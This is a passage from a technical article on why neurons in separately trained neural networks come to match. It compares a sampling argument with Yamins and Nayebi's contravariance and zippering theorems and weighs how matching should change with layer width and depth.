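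To estimate the distance, divide the cloud into $N$ small cells of equal volume, each of which contains about one point from each sample. The side of a cell is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, and so is the average distance between partners under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{distance}\approx C\,N^{-1/d}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the distribution, and the rate holds when $d > 2$. In one or two dimensions, random imbalances between the samples matter more than cell size. A region may hold more points from the first sample than from the second, and the surplus points must then be matched with points further away.

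Halving the distance between matched neurons takes $2^d$ times as many neurons, which is 8 times for $d=3$, about 1,000 times for $d=10$ and about a million times for $d=20$. Two centred activation vectors of length 1 with correlation $r$ are a distance $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ apart, so the distance determines the correlation. If a layer of 64 neurons has a typical matched correlation of 0.40, widening it to 512 neurons would raise the correlation to about 0.60 for $d=10$, but only to about 0.45 for $d=50$.

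What matters is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the neurons vary. A layer whose filters have thousands of weights can have a low effective dimension if training uses only a few kinds of filter, while filters with 27 weights can't vary in more than 27 directions. The argument therefore also helps explain the good match near the input, where layers are narrow but their effective dimension is low.

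The weak point is the assumption that neurons are independent, which holds exactly before training, when each neuron's weights are drawn separately at random. During training, once one neuron detects a feature, the remaining error shrinks, which weakens the gradient pushing other neurons to learn the same feature. In very wide networks with one hidden layer, each neuron affects the others so little that independence becomes a good approximation. In 2023, Damien Ferbach and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent, have a low loss barrier between them after their neurons are reordered. For deeper networks, they assumed that the neurons' weights are independent.

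The argument also doesn't need networks to have any particular neurons in common. In a smooth cloud with no clusters, the partners get closer as $N$ grows, yet no neuron recurs from run to run in any meaningful sense. If the distribution consists of separate types, such as detectors for particular edges, a wide layer behaves differently. Neurons of the same type match almost exactly, and a neuron lacks a partner only when its type is more common in its own network. With $K$ equally likely types, the share of neurons left over is about

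$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\pi N}}.$$

If two networks of equal width each draw their neurons at random from 20 equally common types, about 31% of the neurons in each would have no one-to-one match of the same type at 64 neurons, and about 11% at 512. Measurements at several widths could show whether neurons fall into separate types or vary continuously. If they vary continuously, all the correlations would improve gradually with width, whereas separate types would produce near-perfect pairs and a shrinking share of unmatched neurons.

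### Chance matches and the few direct measurements

Wider layers also produce better matches by chance, because each neuron has more candidates. The highest correlation expected by chance grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the width, so slightly better matches in a wider layer may not indicate better correspondence.

The sampling argument makes this harder to interpret, because it attributes every match to chance. Under this argument, two neurons pair well because both networks drew from the same crowded region, not because a particular neuron recurs. Researchers can learn more by testing whether the neurons match better than random axes in the same layers, which requires repeating the rotation test at every width.

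Few studies have measured neuron matching against width directly, and much of the evidence is indirect, such as the finding that loss barriers fall as networks widen. Brown and colleagues measured both loss barriers and neuron correlation in ResNets and found that wider networks had lower barriers, but not because their neurons correlated better. Wider networks contain more redundant neurons, which may let them tolerate poor matches. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites research from 2019 in which wider models learned more similar representations, but whole layers can become more alike without their individual neurons doing so.

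Comparisons between models of different sizes suggest the opposite. The share of universal neurons was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, and Dravid and colleagues found that the number of mutual pairs grew more slowly than the number of neurons. These models also differ in depth, and Dravid and colleagues compared different model families, so neither result isolates width. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a model's number of parameters and how widely its dimensions recurred. A clean experiment would train the same architecture at several widths from several seeds and report each layer's excess correlation.

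### When a hard task forces neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi attribute correspondence to task difficulty rather than sampling. A network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so two solutions should be more alike. They call this contravariance because the variety of solutions falls as the constraints grow.

Their exact theorem guarantees a match for at least as many neurons as the task requires, a number called $m$. The approximate version allows the linear maps between the networks to have errors $\omega_1$ at the first of two adjacent layers and $\omega_2$ at the next. The guaranteed number of neurons that match to an accuracy $\theta$ is then

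$$m-\left(\frac{\|W\|\,\omega_1+\omega_2}{\kappa}\right)^2,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the size of the second network's weights between the two layers, and the constant $\kappa$ depends on $\theta$ and on the set of networks. If $m$ is 40 and the penalty is 10, at least 30 neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate $\kappa$ for any architecture, so nobody can yet compare the guarantee with a measured count.

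A further theorem, called zippering, requires linear agreement between two networks only at their final layer. If they agree there, their neurons must match one layer earlier. That match implies linear agreement at the earlier layer, so the same reasoning can be repeated layer by layer towards the input. The theorem also requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates the work of others or can substitute for it.

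Without this condition, two layers can pass on the same value using different neurons. For any signal $z$, ReLU($z$) − ReLU(−$z$) equals $z$, so a layer can pass on the sum $a+b$ with four neurons, two for $a$ and two for $b$, or with two neurons that respond to $a+b$ and its negative. Some exceptions remain even in minimal networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove that these exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights, but training doesn't choose weights uniformly from that space, and they leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

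Zippering also has an approximate version. If the final layers disagree by an error $e$, and an error can grow by a factor of at most $L$ with each step back, the share of matched neurons $k$ layers before the final one is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2L^{2k}}{(1-\theta)^2\,d},$$

where $d$ is now the number of neurons in the layer (the paper lets $L$ vary between layers). With 100 neurons, $e=0.5$, $L=2$ and $\theta=0.5$, the guarantee is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back it is below zero and says nothing.

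The theorem's guarantee is strongest near the output and weakest near the input whenever errors can grow from the output back toward the input. In the experiments on convolutional networks, however, correspondence was strongest near the input and weakest near the output. This doesn't refute the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but contravariance doesn't explain how correspondence varies with depth. Filter size and image statistics explain it more directly.

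Yamins and Nayebi support the theory with previously published experiments. One, led by Imran Thobani, compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps predicted one network's responses from the other's accurately before each nonlinearity and much less accurately after it, but the agreement recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities and that the next layer's weights remove what is specific to each seed. Because the experiment measured linear agreement, it supports the theory's premise better than its conclusion about single neurons.

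They also cite the 2025 comparison of ResNet and VGG networks because its one-to-one scores were above chance. But Kapoor and colleagues, who ran that comparison, concluded that their results contrast with contravariance, because alignment appeared long before the networks solved the task. Their argument is stronger, because after one epoch the loss is still high, so $m$ is small and the theorem guarantees little. Most of the alignment already exists by then, so something other than the demands of the finished task must have produced it. The task may still determine which axes survive to the end of training, but the Procrustes scores can't show whether it does.

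The lack of shared axes in vision transformers is easier to reconcile with the theory. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Kapoor and colleagues tested the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status under Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. The neurons in each block's fully connected part should match, and running the rotation test on them would check this.

### Opposite expectations for wide layers

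For a fixed task, the two arguments imply different effects of width. If a task needs 40 neurons, contravariance guarantees a match for 40% of the neurons in a layer of 100 but only 4% in a layer of 1,000. The sampling argument implies that all the neurons match a little better in the wider layer, with partners about 21% closer when $d=10$.

Both could be true of the same networks, since contravariance gives a minimum for neurons the task needs, while the sampling argument concerns the average distance over all neurons. Yamins and Nayebi also doubt that $m/d$ is small in practice. They point out that larger language models, given more data and computing power, keep reaching lower loss, which suggests the extra neurons are useful. A lower loss raises $m$, so the required number of neurons can grow with the width. They propose estimating $m$ by narrowing or pruning a layer, or by retraining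 the network with fewer neurons, and checking when the loss rises.

If the task fixes a core of neurons, the number of close matches should level off as a layer widens, and their share should fall. If neurons are instead independent draws, the share of neurons with a match above any given correlation should rise. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of mutual pairs grew but their share fell, which fits neither expectation neatly.
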